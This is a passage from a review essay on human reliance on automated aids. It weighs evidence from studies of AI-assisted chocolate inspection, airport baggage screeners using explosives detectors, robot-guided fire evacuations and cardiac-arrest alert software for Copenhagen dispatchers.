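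Wiczorek and Meyer take the extra checks of "no target" verdicts, the one effect that held throughout the study, as support for the idea that people are especially afraid of misses. That is a fair reading, but the contrast between the detectors is much less certain. The analysis found no significant effect of detector type on which verdicts students re-checked, in either story or overall. The story did affect re-checking, but mainly in the group with the false-alarm-prone detector. In this study, the claim that false alarms also make people doubt "no target" verdicts, while misses have no such spillover effect, therefore rests only on an apparent pattern in the averages.

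The researchers acknowledge that the tissue version also had a flaw. It was meant to be a neutral choice between two categories, but only one type of picture contained a 3, so students may still have treated it as a search for something they could miss.

### A miss and a false alarm in the same image

A detector can also make both errors at once by marking a harmless spot while the real hazard lies elsewhere. Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld (2023), in *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control*, studied such miscues in an imaginary chocolate factory. Participants looked at photographs of moulds that held 81 chocolate bars and had five seconds to decide whether any bar was faulty. They were first shown a simulated AI's label, "faulty" or "okay". In half of the experiment, a red box also marked the supposed fault.

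The second of the two experiments used only small fractures, which are hard to see. Thirty people took part, and two-thirds of the moulds were faulty. The table shows how often participants gave the wrong answer.

| What the AI did | Errors with verdict only | Errors with verdict and box | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the fault | 32.7% | 1.9% | −30.8 |
| Correctly said "okay" | 2.8% | 2.2% | −0.6 |
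| Missed the fault | 43.1% | 50.9% | +7.8 |
| Said "faulty" about a good mould | 9.5% | 6.7% | −2.8 |
| Said "faulty" but boxed the wrong bar | 29.3% | 54.1% | +24.8 |

The changes for misses and false alarms added up to 5 points, and neither was statistically significant. A box in the wrong place, which combines a miss with a false alarm, raised errors by almost 25 points, so by this measure the combination did far more harm than the two separately.

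However, the comparison makes the box look better than it should on missed faults, because the AI's verdict was wrong in those cases and people did badly even without boxes. When the AI boxed the wrong bar, its verdict of "faulty" was still correct, and people who saw only the verdict did fairly well because of it. With boxes, people made about as many errors after a miscue (54.1%) as after a plain miss (50.9%), so the misplaced box removed the benefit of a correct verdict rather than creating a new and worse kind of failure.

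Eye tracking showed that after a miscue, people spent 1.6 seconds on the rest of the mould, compared with 2.6 seconds when there was no box, and looked at the real fault in 54% of trials instead of 75%. They seem to have checked the box, found a perfect bar inside it and concluded that the AI was wrong about the whole mould. Someone who had blindly accepted the AI's verdict would have been right every time. People therefore relied too much on the box when deciding where to look, and too little on the verdict.

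The same shortcut did no harm after an ordinary false alarm. People saw that the boxed bar was fine, answered a second sooner than they did without the box, and were nearly always right. Müller and colleagues attribute this to the material. A smooth bar of chocolate has nothing on it that could be mistaken for a fracture, while a block of cheese in a suitcase can be mistaken for explosive.

The design also leaves out the cry wolf effect. All participants worked with the same mixture of errors, and about 85% of the "faulty" verdicts were correct. The experiment therefore measured how a false alarm affects the current decision, not how hundreds of them affect someone's response to the next alarm. Dixon and colleagues compared groups with different detectors, so their results include that longer-term damage. This is probably one reason why false alarms seem harmless in the chocolate factory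 study but damaging in the gauge study.

### What a miss costs

The chocolate results give a rough estimate of how many extra false alarms are worth accepting to avoid one AI miss. With boxes, people wrongly passed 50.9% of the faulty moulds that the AI missed and 1.9% of those where it found the fault. They wrongly rejected 6.7% of good moulds after a false alarm and 2.2% without one. On average, each miss avoided therefore stops people from passing 0.49 faulty moulds, while each extra false alarm adds 0.045 wrongly rejected good ones. Even if throwing away good chocolate were as bad as selling faulty chocolate, avoiding one miss would be worth about 11 extra false alarms. If selling faulty chocolate were ten times as bad, the figure would be about 110.

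The results of Dixon's gauge task were the opposite. The reported agreement rates imply that students with the false-alarm-prone detector failed to report 7% of all faults, compared with about 4% for students with the miss-prone one. The first group also reported faults in about 30% of fault-free trials, compared with 18% for the second. Because the false-alarm-prone detector led to more of both errors, it would still be the worse one if missed faults were given more weight.

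The difference comes mainly from how well people could find hazards on their own. The students at the gauge caught 95% of the faults that the miss-prone detector missed. They knew it missed most faults, expected a fault in half the trials and had at least 18 seconds to spot it, and under those conditions a detector's miss is nearly harmless. If they had caught fewer than about 91%, the false-alarm-prone detector would have left fewer faults unreported. In the chocolate task, people caught only about half of the faults that the AI missed, and a screener who almost never sees a bomb may not search much harder than they did.

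People also judge misses more harshly than false alarms when errors are easy to see, as the railway ratings described earlier showed. Müller notes that most studies in which false alarms did more damage used difficult detection tasks, so their results may not apply when people can see every object and every mistake. But ratings do not show which error would lead people to overlook more hazards.

When misses do serious harm, there is good reason to accept many false alarms, but only while people still examine the alarms. The figure of 110 depends on people still catching 98% of correctly boxed faults after rejecting many empty boxes. Dixon's students took four times as long over true alarms even though fewer than half of their alarms were false. Where hazards are rare, nearly all alarms are false, and people who have stopped checking what the detector marks can overlook a hazard even if the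 detector never misses one.

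## What happens when baggage screeners work with automated detection?

Trained screeners recognise most of an explosives detector's false alarms as false. But they dismiss many true alarms when the bomb is hard to make out, and they miss more knives when the detector draws a frame around the wrong object. Researchers have also claimed that screeners rely too much on the absence of an alarm, but the evidence for this is weaker. Several of the experiments tested certified professionals on realistic images, which is rare in this field, although one psychologist, Adrian Schwaninger, co-wrote nearly all of those studies.

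### The job and its alarm procedures

Modern cabin-baggage machines show each bag from two angles, and screeners take 15 seconds to make a decision from those images. European rules require a break of at least ten minutes after about 20 minutes of continuous screening. Real threats are so rare that airports add artificial ones. Software inserts stored pictures of guns, knives and bombs into the images of passengers' bags, and testers carry dummy weapons through the checkpoint. These artificial threats raise the share of bags with an apparent threat to about 2–4%.

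Countries differ on whether a screener may overrule a red frame, according to *Science & Security* (2019), the newsletter of CASRA, a Zurich research centre that supplies images and simulators for some of these experiments. Under on-screen alarm resolution, a screener may dismiss the alarm. Under an automated decision, every framed bag goes to secondary search, so she cannot let a bomb through by dismissing a true alarm, and her own judgement matters mainly for bags that raise no alarm. But at the false alarm rates of current multi-view machines, 60 to 200 of every 1,000 harmless bags would need a secondary search, which is why some countries still let screeners resolve alarms on screen.

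Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, tested a different arrangement for subway checkpoints. The paper also calls it "automated decision", but it automates the opposite half of the job. The system hid every bag that the detector judged safe, and the operator checked only the bags with alarms, so operators had to trust the detector whenever it raised no alarm. With a detector that was right 70% of the time, the system would hide nine of every 30 bags that contained a forbidden item, and the students who used it found that unacceptable. Students whose detector was right 90% of the time rated the arrangement above the alternatives, although it would still hide three of every 30 such bags. Only six students used each level of accuracy, so these ratings are weak evidence of what operators would accept.

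### When the frame marks the wrong object

For their 2025 experiment on miscues, Huegli and colleagues recruited 112 certified screeners at an international airport. They excluded seven who had found unusually few weapons and six who had not finished, leaving 99. The screeners practised on 66 images with feedback and then searched 534 test images without it. The test images contained 64 bombs, 32 guns and 32 knives. The researchers told the screeners the detector's hit and false alarm rates and warned them that a frame might mark the wrong place, but did not say how often.

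The groups differed only in where the detector's 32 wrong alarms appeared.

| Group | Wrong alarms on harmless bags | Wrong alarms on bags with a gun | Wrong alarms on bags with a knife | Bombs found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms only | 32 | 0 | 0 | 93% |
| Mixed | 16 | 8 | 8 | 90% |
| Miscues only | 0 | 16 | 16 | 92% |

Screeners in both groups with miscues found about 8 percentage points fewer of the knives than those who saw only ordinary false alarms. For guns, which are larger and vary less in shape, the only significant difference was between the mixed group and the group with false alarms only. The groups did not differ significantly in how many bombs they found, how fast they answered or how much they said they trusted the detector.

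Most knives in the mixed group, and half of those in the miscues-only group, had no misplaced frame near them. If misplaced frames caused the whole average gap of 8 points, each one therefore lowered the chance of finding the knife by about 16 points in the miscues-only group and 32 points in the mixed group. Huegli and colleagues suggest that screeners who saw only miscues learned to treat a frame around something harmless as a sign that a weapon was somewhere else. That would explain why half as many miscues reduced detection about as much in the mixed group. But the mixed group also found fewer guns, and nobody measured the screeners' unaided skill beforehand, so this group may by chance have had slightly weaker screeners.

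A knife counted as found only if the screener clicked on it. A screener who stopped the bag because of the frame but never saw the knife scored a miss, even though a colleague at a checkpoint might have opened the bag and found it. Complying with an alarm meant clicking on the framed object, so a screener who spotted the knife and clicked on that instead counted as not complying. The miscues-only group complied least with wrong alarms, which Huegli and colleagues take as evidence that its members adapted to the detector. But some of the difference may be because they found guns and knives and clicked on those instead.

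The experiment compares one kind of wrong alarm with another. All three groups had the detector, so the results cannot show whether it helps overall. Screeners might find many more bombs with it and slightly fewer knives, or they might do just as well without it.

Huegli and colleagues also take the screeners' ability to tell true alarms from false ones as evidence against complacency. This ability shows that the screeners looked carefully inside the frames, but not how carefully they looked at the rest of the bag, where the missed knives were.

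Earlier researchers found larger effects. In 2005, Goh, Wiegmann and Madhavan gave students a similar task, with knives hidden in black-and-white X-ray images. According to Huegli and colleagues, the students benefited when the detector marked the knife, especially if the detector was reliable, but missed most of the knives when it marked something else. The problem was already known in medicine, where Eugenio Alberdi and his co-workers found in 2004 that radiologists reading mammograms gained less from computer prompts that were in the wrong place.

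Huegli and colleagues think that coloured images may have protected their screeners, because colour makes weapons stand out. Training may have helped too. The detectors also had different targets. Goh's detector looked for knives, so a misplaced mark gave students the wrong location for the knife. An explosives detector gives no information about knives, so a screener who decides that the framed object is not a bomb still knows that she has to look for other weapons.

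An aid could avoid misplaced frames by warning the screener about the whole bag without marking a spot. Goh's (2005) dissertation, *Effects of Automation Failures During a Visual Inspection Task*, compared an aid that drew a green circle around the suspected object with one that drew a green border around the whole image. Overall, participants used the circle better. Making the aid more reliable helped those using the circle but hardly helped those using the border.

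Goh then took the aid away for a second session. People who had used it did better than people who had never had one, and those who had used the more reliable circle benefited most. Eye tracking showed that the circle had led them to look at the target for longer, which may have taught them to recognise it. This is some evidence that aids don't erode skill, at least over two sessions. It also means that an airport that stopped using location marks would lose this benefit.

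### Why rare threats could make miscues worse

In the experiment by Huegli and colleagues, 24% of the images contained a weapon. They expect miscues to do more harm at real checkpoints, where weapons are rarer, because people who seldom find what they are looking for tend to miss it more often and may be more easily misled by a cue. They did not vary how common weapons were, so the experiment did not test this prediction.

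Their design gives another reason. Every bag with a frame around a harmless object also contained a gun or knife in the miscues-only group, compared with half of such bags in the mixed group. A screener in the miscues-only group who dismissed a frame therefore had a strong reason to keep searching, whether or not she knew it.

At a checkpoint she would have no such reason. Suppose that one bag in 1,000 contains a knife and that the detector wrongly frames something in 7% of bags, whether or not they contain a knife. Among 100,000 bags, it would wrongly frame something in 6,993 bags without a knife and seven with one. After she finds that the framed object is harmless, the chance that the bag contains a knife is still one in 1,000. She will examine a frame, find nothing and clear the bag thousands of times, and she will nearly always be right. If that becomes routine, she may also clear the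 seven bags where the knife is outside the frame.

However, misplaced frames appear on only 7% of the bags with knives here, compared with a quarter or half in the experiment, which limits the total harm they can do. If each one lowered the chance of finding the knife by 16 to 32 points, screeners would miss only 1 to 2 percentage points more knives. Even if they missed the knife every time a frame was misplaced, the increase could not exceed 7 points. The 8-point gap therefore probably overstates the total harm at a checkpoint with this detector, even if each misplaced frame does more harm there than in the laboratory.

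### When the bomb is hard to see

Screeners in the 2025 experiment found at least 90% of the bombs, partly because trained people can recognise the wires, detonator and power source. Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger (2022), in *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty*, made the task much harder by building every bomb, gun and knife into an electronic device, such as a notebook computer or a kettle. They wanted to know whether airports with explosives detectors could let passengers leave electronics in their bags. Leaving them in speeds up the queue but clutters the image.

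The experiment tested 100 professional screeners, and the analysis covered 98 of them. One group viewed devices in separate trays without a detector. A second viewed the same trays with a detector, and a third used the detector to search for bombs in devices inside packed bags. Each screener searched 384 images, 16 of which contained a bomb. The detector drew a frame around 12 of the bombs and raised 34 false alarms.

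| What screeners with the detector did | Devices in trays | Devices inside bags |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped framed bombs | 58% | 46% |
| Accepted false alarms | 13% | 8% |
| Missed unframed bombs | 60% | 82% |

Screeners with trays found more bombs with the detector than without it. But combining the figures for framed and unframed bombs gives an overall detection rate of about 54% with trays and 39% with packed bags, while the detector alone flagged 75% of the bombs. Screeners would have found more bombs by stopping every framed bag and no others.

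The researchers call this a cry-wolf effect. The term is slightly misleading because the screeners did not treat all alarms alike. They dismissed about nine in ten false alarms but only about half of the true ones. A simpler explanation is that they looked inside the frame, could not see a bomb and trusted their eyes. This fits an earlier study by the same team, in which screeners complied less when the bombs were difficult to detect. CASRA (2021) summarises that work as showing how the detector's reliability and the screener's unaided performance relate to their joint results. Screeners are most likely to overrule an alarm when they cannot see the bomb themselves, which is when the alarm is most valuable.

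This is clearly under-reliance, because the screeners could have followed the alarms. About one alarm in four was true, so following them all would have meant about three unnecessary searches for each bomb found, and missing a bomb is far worse than three unnecessary searches.

Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger also conclude that screeners relied too much on the absence of an alarm, because they missed most of the bombs the detector had not framed. That conclusion is much less secure, because people also miss well-hidden bombs without a detector. The unaided group found fewer bombs than the 54% found by the aided group with trays, so it missed at least 46%. If the unframed bombs were about as difficult as the rest, the absence of an alarm explains at most 14 points of the 60% miss rate. The study had no unaided group with devices inside bags, so we can't tell how much of the 82% miss rate is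 due to the detector. Each screener also saw only four unframed bombs.

Even if the absence of a frame made the screeners less careful, this was not obviously a mistake. Only four of the 338 images without a frame contained a bomb, and the researchers write that the screeners' reliance seems rational.

In this experiment, the detector never put a frame on an image with a gun or knife, and screeners found no fewer of these weapons with the detector than without it. This gives some reassurance that screeners with an explosives detector will still look properly for other weapons. The harm in the 2025 experiment therefore seems to come from frames in the wrong place rather than from simply having a detector.

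### What sending every alarm to secondary search would change

Both teams led by Huegli recommend sending every bag with an alarm to secondary search, as Hättenschwiler, Sterchi and colleagues (2018) had already suggested in *Automation in airport security X-ray screening of cabin baggage*. The next table uses the 2022 figures to estimate roughly what that would achieve. It assumes that secondary search finds every bomb and that screeners keep judging unframed bags as they did in the experiment.

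| | Bombs stopped | Harmless bags searched |
|---|---|---|
| Devices in trays, screener resolves alarms | 54% | 9% |
| Devices in trays, every alarm searched | 85% | 18% |
| Devices inside bags, screener resolves alarms | 39% | 4% |
| Devices inside bags, every alarm searched | 80% | 13% |

When devices are inside bags, the rule would double the share of bombs stopped but more than triple the number of harmless bags searched. That looks worthwhile for hidden bombs. The potential gain was much smaller in the 2025 experiment, where screeners already found at least 90% of the bombs.

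Newer scanners that use computed tomography to build a three-dimensional image could reduce the number of harmless bags searched. Huegli and colleagues expect false alarm rates of 5% or less and argue that airports could then search every alarmed bag without extra staff. That may be optimistic, because if screeners behaved as they did with packed bags in 2022, a detector with a 5% false alarm rate would still raise the share of harmless bags searched from about 3% to 8%.

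The rule would also send bags with misplaced frames to a colleague, who may find the knife if she opens the bag and looks for more than explosives. It would not help catch bombs that the detector leaves unframed. Both of Huegli's teams therefore say that screeners must keep searching every image themselves. Neither team tested whether people search as carefully once decisions about all the alarms are automated. If people search less carefully, the bomb figures in the table are too high.

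### Do experienced screeners over-rely more than novices?

Chavaillaz and colleagues compared certified screeners with students. The detector improved the students' sensitivity but left the screeners' almost unchanged, yet the screeners were more likely to follow its alarms and to go along with it when it raised none. At first, this seems to show that the experts relied too much on a detector that barely helped them.

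It is less certain that the detector increased students' sensitivity more than screeners'. Each group had 15 people, and the difference between their gains fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06). The result is clearer for locating weapons. With the detector, students located 57% of weapons instead of 42%, while screeners located 78% instead of 74%, a change that could be due to chance.

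Sensitivity also doesn't measure how willing screeners are to stop a bag, which matters at a checkpoint. Both groups became more willing when they had the detector. Converted into rates, the reported averages show that screeners without it stopped about 76% of bags with a weapon and 6% of harmless ones, while those with it stopped about 84% and 9%. They were no better at telling the two kinds of bag apart, but they missed about a third fewer weapons. (The paper's discussion says screeners became less willing to stop bags, but its own formula and figures show the opposite.) An airport would probably accept the extra false alarms to catch more weapons, although it could get the same result by telling screeners to be more cautious.

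Screeners over-rely on a detector when they follow it further than its accuracy justifies. They could not do so in this experiment when the detector gave no alarm, because it never missed a weapon. They cleared 96% of the bags that set off no alarm, which was slightly too few, since none of those bags contained a weapon. The screeners did not know this, because the researchers had told them only that the system might sometimes fail. They might have searched just as little if the detector had missed weapons, but this experiment cannot show that, and Chavaillaz and colleagues list it as a question for later research.

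If anything, the screeners followed the detector's alarms too little. They stopped 76% of the bags that triggered an alarm, which the researchers note is very close to the detector's 75% reliability. But that 75% counts a frame around the wrong object as an error even when the bag contains a weapon and should be stopped. Depending on how the researchers applied the percentage, between 80% and 88% of alarms came from bags with a weapon. A screener who stopped every bag that triggered an alarm would have caught every weapon and stopped between 14% and 25% of harmless bags.

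Chavaillaz and colleagues suggest that experts used the detector to confirm decisions they had already made, while students used it to guide their search. That would fit the results, but they did not ask participants how they used it. They cite a weak and non-significant correlation between screeners' experience and their trust, which is little evidence for this explanation. Participants could also switch the detector off or limit it to a general warning about the bag. Three of the 15 screeners never turned it on and are left out of the compliance figures, so those figures describe only experts who chose to use the detector at least some of the time.

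### Does a queue make people lean on the detector?

A screener with a long queue has a reason to rely more on the detector. Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, tested the effect of time pressure on 45 people with no screening experience. Some had five seconds for each image and the others had ten. After a glimpse of the whole bag, they could see only a small window of it at a time, which they moved with the mouse. This let the researchers record how much of each bag each person searched.

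For half of the 240 images, a detector indicated "threat" or "no threat" without marking a location. It was right 85% of the time, with eight false alarms and one missed weapon in each block of 60 images.

People given five seconds per bag were right 84% of the time, compared with 90% for those given ten. Most of the difference came from missed weapons, but some of these misses may be unfinished searches, because anyone who ran out of time was counted as having cleared the bag. Accuracy was 86% with the detector and 88% without it.

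People also uncovered less of a harmless bag before clearing it when they had the detector. This is more direct evidence that they relied on the detector when it reported no threat than the miss rates from the electronics experiment, because it records the search itself. But it isn't evidence of over-reliance, because those reports were right 22 times out of 23, and the detector missed only two weapons per person, too few to show whether the shorter searches did any harm.

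Time pressure did not measurably increase dependence on the detector. Rieger and colleagues note that this conflicts with earlier experiments by Stephen Rice and others, in which people followed an aid more under extreme time pressure. They point out that those experiments set much tighter time limits and used very reliable aids. They also suggest that their own participants were sensible not to depend on the detector too much, since most did better without it.

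That defence works for people who had ten seconds, whose sensitivity was 2.81 against the detector's 2.59, but not for those who had five, whose sensitivity was 1.96. Since the five-second group was clearly worse than the detector, they should have given its results more weight than the ten-second group did. There was no sign that they did.

Rieger and colleagues placed 70% of the weapons in the same quarter of the image, so participants could learn where to look. With ten seconds, participants were equally accurate wherever the weapon was, but with five they were almost 5 points less accurate when it lay outside the usual quarter. A red frame is a much stronger hint about where to look, so a miscue, which puts the frame in the wrong place, may well do more harm when screeners are rushed. The experiment could not test this because its detector did not mark locations.

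## Do people follow automated guidance in an emergency?

In staged fires, people nearly always follow a guide robot's directions, even when they have just watched it get lost. Emergency dispatchers in Copenhagen, by contrast, hardly changed what they did when software alerted them to a possible cardiac arrest. Most participants in the robot experiments had no strong reason to refuse the robot's directions, although researchers often cite these experiments as proof that people over-rely on machines when they feel threatened.

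### The staged fire

In the best-known experiment, *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016), Robinette, Li and colleagues tested whether people who had seen a robot perform badly would still follow it in an emergency. Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes the procedure. Each of the 42 volunteers, most of them college students, followed a brightly coloured robot with "Emergency Guide Robot" written on its side to a conference room. A hidden researcher controlled the robot. For some volunteers, it first went into the wrong room and drove around in a circle twice.

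The volunteers filled in a survey about robots and read a magazine article in a conference room with the door closed. Nobody had told them to expect an emergency. Meanwhile, the researchers filled the hallway outside with artificial smoke, which set off a smoke alarm. When a volunteer opened the door, she saw the smoke and the robot, which was now lit up in red and pointing its arms toward an exit at the back of the building. She could go that way or leave through the doorway she had come in by, which had exit signs.

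The main experiment had 26 participants. The robot led half of them efficiently to the conference room and the other half by a roundabout route. All 26 followed it in the emergency. The researchers then ran three small follow-up studies to find out what would make people refuse to follow it.

| What the robot did | People | What they did in the emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Led them efficiently to the room | 13 | All followed it |
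| Took a roundabout route to the room | 13 | All followed it |
| Broke down before the emergency (two studies) | 10 | 9 or 10 followed it |
| Pointed to a dark room during the emergency | 6 | 2 went in, 2 waited beside the robot, 2 left by the marked exit |

The group sizes come from *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations*, a set of slides by Wagner, one of the researchers. In the breakdown studies, the robot stopped moving for several participants and an experimenter told them it had broken down. Reports differ on whether one of these ten people refused to follow it. Robinette told R&D World that three of the 42 participants left by the marked exit, two of them in the dark-room study. But *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon* (Wagner, Robinette and Howard, 2018) reports that 27 of 29 people followed or stood by the robot after it had failed, leaving two who did not.

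The details of the dark-room study come from Gizmodo. A couch partly blocked the door, and two of the six people squeezed past it. Another two stood with the robot until the researchers came to get them. All six later said they would not trust the robot again.

### Was it a mistake to follow the robot?

Robinette and his colleagues call the behaviour "overtrust", but in the main experiment the robot pointed to a real exit, so nobody who followed it made a commission error. Whether they over-relied on it depends on what they could have known. They had some reason to follow it, since it was labelled as an emergency guide and there was smoke in the hallway they had come through. The 13 who had seen it get lost had more reason for doubt, because a robot that cannot find a conference room may not be able to find an exit either. But they might have assumed that it got its information about the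 fire from the building's alarm system, which did not depend on the robot's ability to navigate.

A fire-safety engineer may also want people to follow a robot to an unfamiliar exit. People tend to leave a building through the door they entered by, and Wagner's slides cite the 2003 Station nightclub fire, in which 100 people died, as an example of the crush that can result. A robot that can overcome this habit could save lives, but the same willingness to follow would lead to deaths if its directions were bad.

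The experiment had no group without a robot, so it does not show how many people would have chosen the back exit anyway. It was also too small to show that the robot's earlier mistakes made no difference. Even if one person in five would refuse to follow a robot that had just got lost, there would be about a 5% chance of all 13 following it (0.8¹³).

The dark-room study is better evidence of over-reliance, because the robot's direction was wrong and people could see that. But it had only six participants, and only two of them followed the robot's direction. The two who waited beside the robot are harder to classify, because they neither entered the room nor used the exit they knew about. In a real fire, waiting could have been just as dangerous as entering the room.

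### Why did they follow it?

The researchers suggest that the robot became an "authority figure" that people were more likely to trust under the time pressure of an emergency. The label on its side and its lit-up arms may have added to this impression. But the volunteers had agreed to take part in a study, and the researchers had asked them to follow the robot to the conference room, so they may have thought they were still supposed to follow it. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, the researchers raised this possibility, and also suggested that the volunteers may have been acting out of politeness or that young students may trust technology more.

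The breakdown studies offer some evidence that people were not simply obeying the experimenter. If they followed the robot because he had vouched for it, many should have refused to follow it after he told them it had broken down, but at most one of the ten did. However, when the robot lit up and pointed after the breakdown, people may have thought that someone had repaired it or that the breakdown was part of the study.

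Participants may also have followed the robot because they did not believe they were in danger. They gave the emergency low scores for realism. Several told the researchers that they had explained away the risk as part of the experiment, and others said that they saw and smelled the smoke but did not feel in immediate danger. Following the robot would seem safe to someone who thinks there is no fire. Wagner and colleagues reply that people followed the robot whether or not they found the experiment realistic. This does not rule out disbelief as an explanation, because everyone in the main experiment followed the robot, so the researchers could not compare their answers with those of people who refused.

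Stress would be the opposite explanation, because it requires people to believe they are in danger. Wagner and colleagues cite research showing that people in emergencies become passive and willing to accept most instructions, and suggest that adrenaline makes people focus on the most obvious way out. Participants did report more confusion during the emergency, but that is weak evidence of fear. Each explanation may be true of different people.

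A deadline alone doesn't seem to make people disregard a robot's past mistakes, as the real smoke seemed to. In *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017) asked people to find their way out of a virtual maze and let them choose whether to use a guide robot. As Wagner and colleagues describe this line of work, one version offered a bonus of up to $1 for speed, and another gave participants 30 seconds to get out and "survive". After the robot had guided them badly once, the share who chose to follow it fell by 30% in the bonus version and by 50% in the emergency version. People in the emergency version were also less likely to follow it in the first place, so the simulated threat made them more careful.

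In the simulations, but not in the smoky hallway of the real building, participants were asked whether they wanted the robot's help, which reminded them that they could refuse. This difference may matter more than fear. Few participants in the hallway noticed the exit sign, and most of their attention was on the robot. Wagner and colleagues conclude that some of them may not have realised they had a choice, in which case following the robot was not a decision to trust it. *Exploring Human Compliance Toward a Package Delivery Robot* (Washburn, Shrestha and colleagues, 2022) also suggests that selective attention may explain why people follow faulty robots. But all of the participants in the hallway had recently walked in through the other door, so they knew a way out even if they missed the sign.

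The robot's physical presence may have contributed too. Wagner and colleagues describe an experiment in which people were willing to throw books in the bin when a robot in the same room told them to, but not when it told them over a video link. They also describe a 2017 study by Booth and colleagues in which a robot asked students, who did not know they were in an experiment, to let it into a locked dormitory. Individuals let it in about 80% of the time when it was disguised as a food-delivery robot. Fifteen people thought it might be carrying a bomb, and 13 of them still let it in. So people can go along with a robot even without an alarm, a deadline or an experimenter to please. However, holding a door is a favour, and people can do it without trusting the robot's judgement over their own.

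Participants' answers about trust do not help much in choosing between these explanations. When asked whether they had trusted the robot, 81% indicated that following it meant they had. Wagner and colleagues think people inferred this afterwards from their own behaviour. If so, the answers do not explain why they followed the robot.

The 2016 paper, as quoted in The Christian Science Monitor, concludes that robots in dangerous situations must either work perfectly or clearly indicate when they are malfunctioning. The second option looks doubtful, because several participants in the study had heard a person say that the robot was broken, and nearly all of them followed it anyway. An indication during the emergency might work better, since only an error at that stage persuaded people not to follow the robot.

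### Did later experiments repeat the result?

Wagner's group has since found again, with more participants, that people follow the robot. In the procedure described in *Learning Evacuee Models from Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* (2023), an experimenter introduced each person to the robot and said that it would guide them to the place where they would do a reading task. The robot led them to a cubicle and stayed in the room. When the alarm sounded, it turned to face the door, gestured towards it, and then directed them to a more distant, unfamiliar exit. *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2023) notes that participants could also leave the way they had come.

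*Characterizing evacuee behavior during a robot guided evacuation* (2023) compared a single robot that led people all the way out with a chain of stationary robots that each pointed to the next. The study had 112 participants, some alone and some in groups, and 95.28% followed the robots' guidance. That percentage does not correspond to a whole number of people out of 112, but it fits 101 out of 106, so the researchers may have left a few people out of the calculation. People waited about as long before leaving under either system, but they got out faster with several robots.

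This is good evidence that the high rate of following in 2016 was not a fluke. The robot in this procedure guided people to the cubicle without getting lost, so the result does not repeat the more surprising finding. The experimenter also introduced the robot as a guide, so the newer experiments do not separate the robot's authority from the experimenter's any better than the first one did.

People may be more likely to follow a crowd than a robot. In a simulation described in *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies* (2020), most participants followed groups of people running towards a different exit from the robot's. Wagner reviewed the field in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (2021) and found only one test, outside his own research, that used a physical robot with human evacuees. In that test, by Boukas and colleagues in 2015, about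 12% of the evacuees followed the robot. The gap between 12% and 95% is large, but the experiments differed in so many ways that the crowd may not be the reason for it.

Wagner warns against assuming that laboratory results show how people would react to a real emergency. He also notes that a robot needs a map of the building, and if someone has closed an exit since the map was last updated, the robot could still lead people there. They would be relying on a route that had probably been correct at every earlier drill.

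### Cardiac arrest alerts in Copenhagen

When someone's heart stops, starting chest compressions early can make a large difference, but the dispatcher has to recognise the cardiac arrest from what the caller says before explaining what to do. In *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021) tested software that listened to real emergency calls in Copenhagen and estimated the probability of a cardiac arrest every second. If the estimate passed a threshold, a conspicuous alert could appear on the dispatcher's main screen. Dispatchers could ignore the alert, but if they accepted it, they were told to send an ambulance and a physician-staffed vehicle at once.

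Over the trial's 16 months, the software processed 169,049 calls and flagged 5,847 as suspected cardiac arrests. The researchers randomised 5,242 of those, showing the alert in 2,581 calls and suppressing it in 2,661. They then excluded the false alerts and some other calls, such as those where someone had started resuscitation before phoning. That left 654 confirmed cardiac arrests.

| | Alert shown | Alert suppressed |
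|---|---|---|
| Confirmed cardiac arrests | 318 | 336 |
| Recognised by the dispatcher | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
| Average time from start of call to recognition | 1.7 minutes | 1.7 minutes |
| Time from alert to recognition | 20 seconds | 22 seconds |
| Resuscitation instructions started | 206 (64.8%) | 208 (61.9%) |

The difference in recognition was not statistically significant (P = 0.15). By a rough calculation from the counts, the true effect could be anywhere from a loss of 2 percentage points to a gain of 7. Dispatchers recognised the arrest about 20 seconds after the software did, whether or not they could see the alert, so they seem to have kept listening until the caller convinced them.

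Blomberg and colleagues write that dispatchers did not comply with the alerts, and calculate that full compliance would have led to 54 more recognised cardiac arrests. But 32 of those were in the group whose alerts were suppressed, so dispatchers had no alert to comply with. Dispatchers who were shown the alerts failed to recognise the other 22. They would have missed about 30 at the other group's rate, so the best guess is that the alerts helped them recognise eight more.

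The trial also had little chance of finding a large benefit. Blomberg and colleagues designed it to detect an improvement of ten percentage points, but dispatchers without alerts already recognised 90.5% of these arrests, so the alerts could have added at most 9.5 points. Across all calls that the software processed, dispatchers recognised 77.5% of arrests and the software recognised 85.0%. The dispatchers' higher recognition rate in the trial suggests that the software mostly caught arrests that dispatchers also found easy to recognise, although the exclusions may account for some of the difference.

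The dispatchers had good reason to be sceptical, since only 17.8% of the alerts were true. But about two-thirds of the 4,283 false alerts came in calls that got the full cardiac arrest response anyway, so obeying every alert would have sent only 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens. That is an increase of 2.7%, or about 28 ambulances for each additional arrest recognised. This seems justified if recognition improves the patient's chances, and on that view the dispatchers relied too little on the alerts. However, the trial's outcomes were recognition and resuscitation instructions, so it does not show how many lives those 28 ambulances would save.

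Blomberg and colleagues say they should have given the dispatchers more training, and they recommend reducing the software's false alerts. They also note that dispatchers may have learned from the alerts and so improved on calls without them, which would hide some of the software's benefit.

The trial provides less evidence about whether dispatchers rely on the absence of an alert. Dispatchers in the group with suppressed alerts got no prompts during real arrests and still recognised nine in ten of them, which is mildly reassuring. But they could not tell whether the software was running, and server problems kept it from processing a quarter of all calls, so they had little reason to treat a call without an alert as safe. They might have started to do so if the software had been dependable.

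### Why evacuees followed and dispatchers did not

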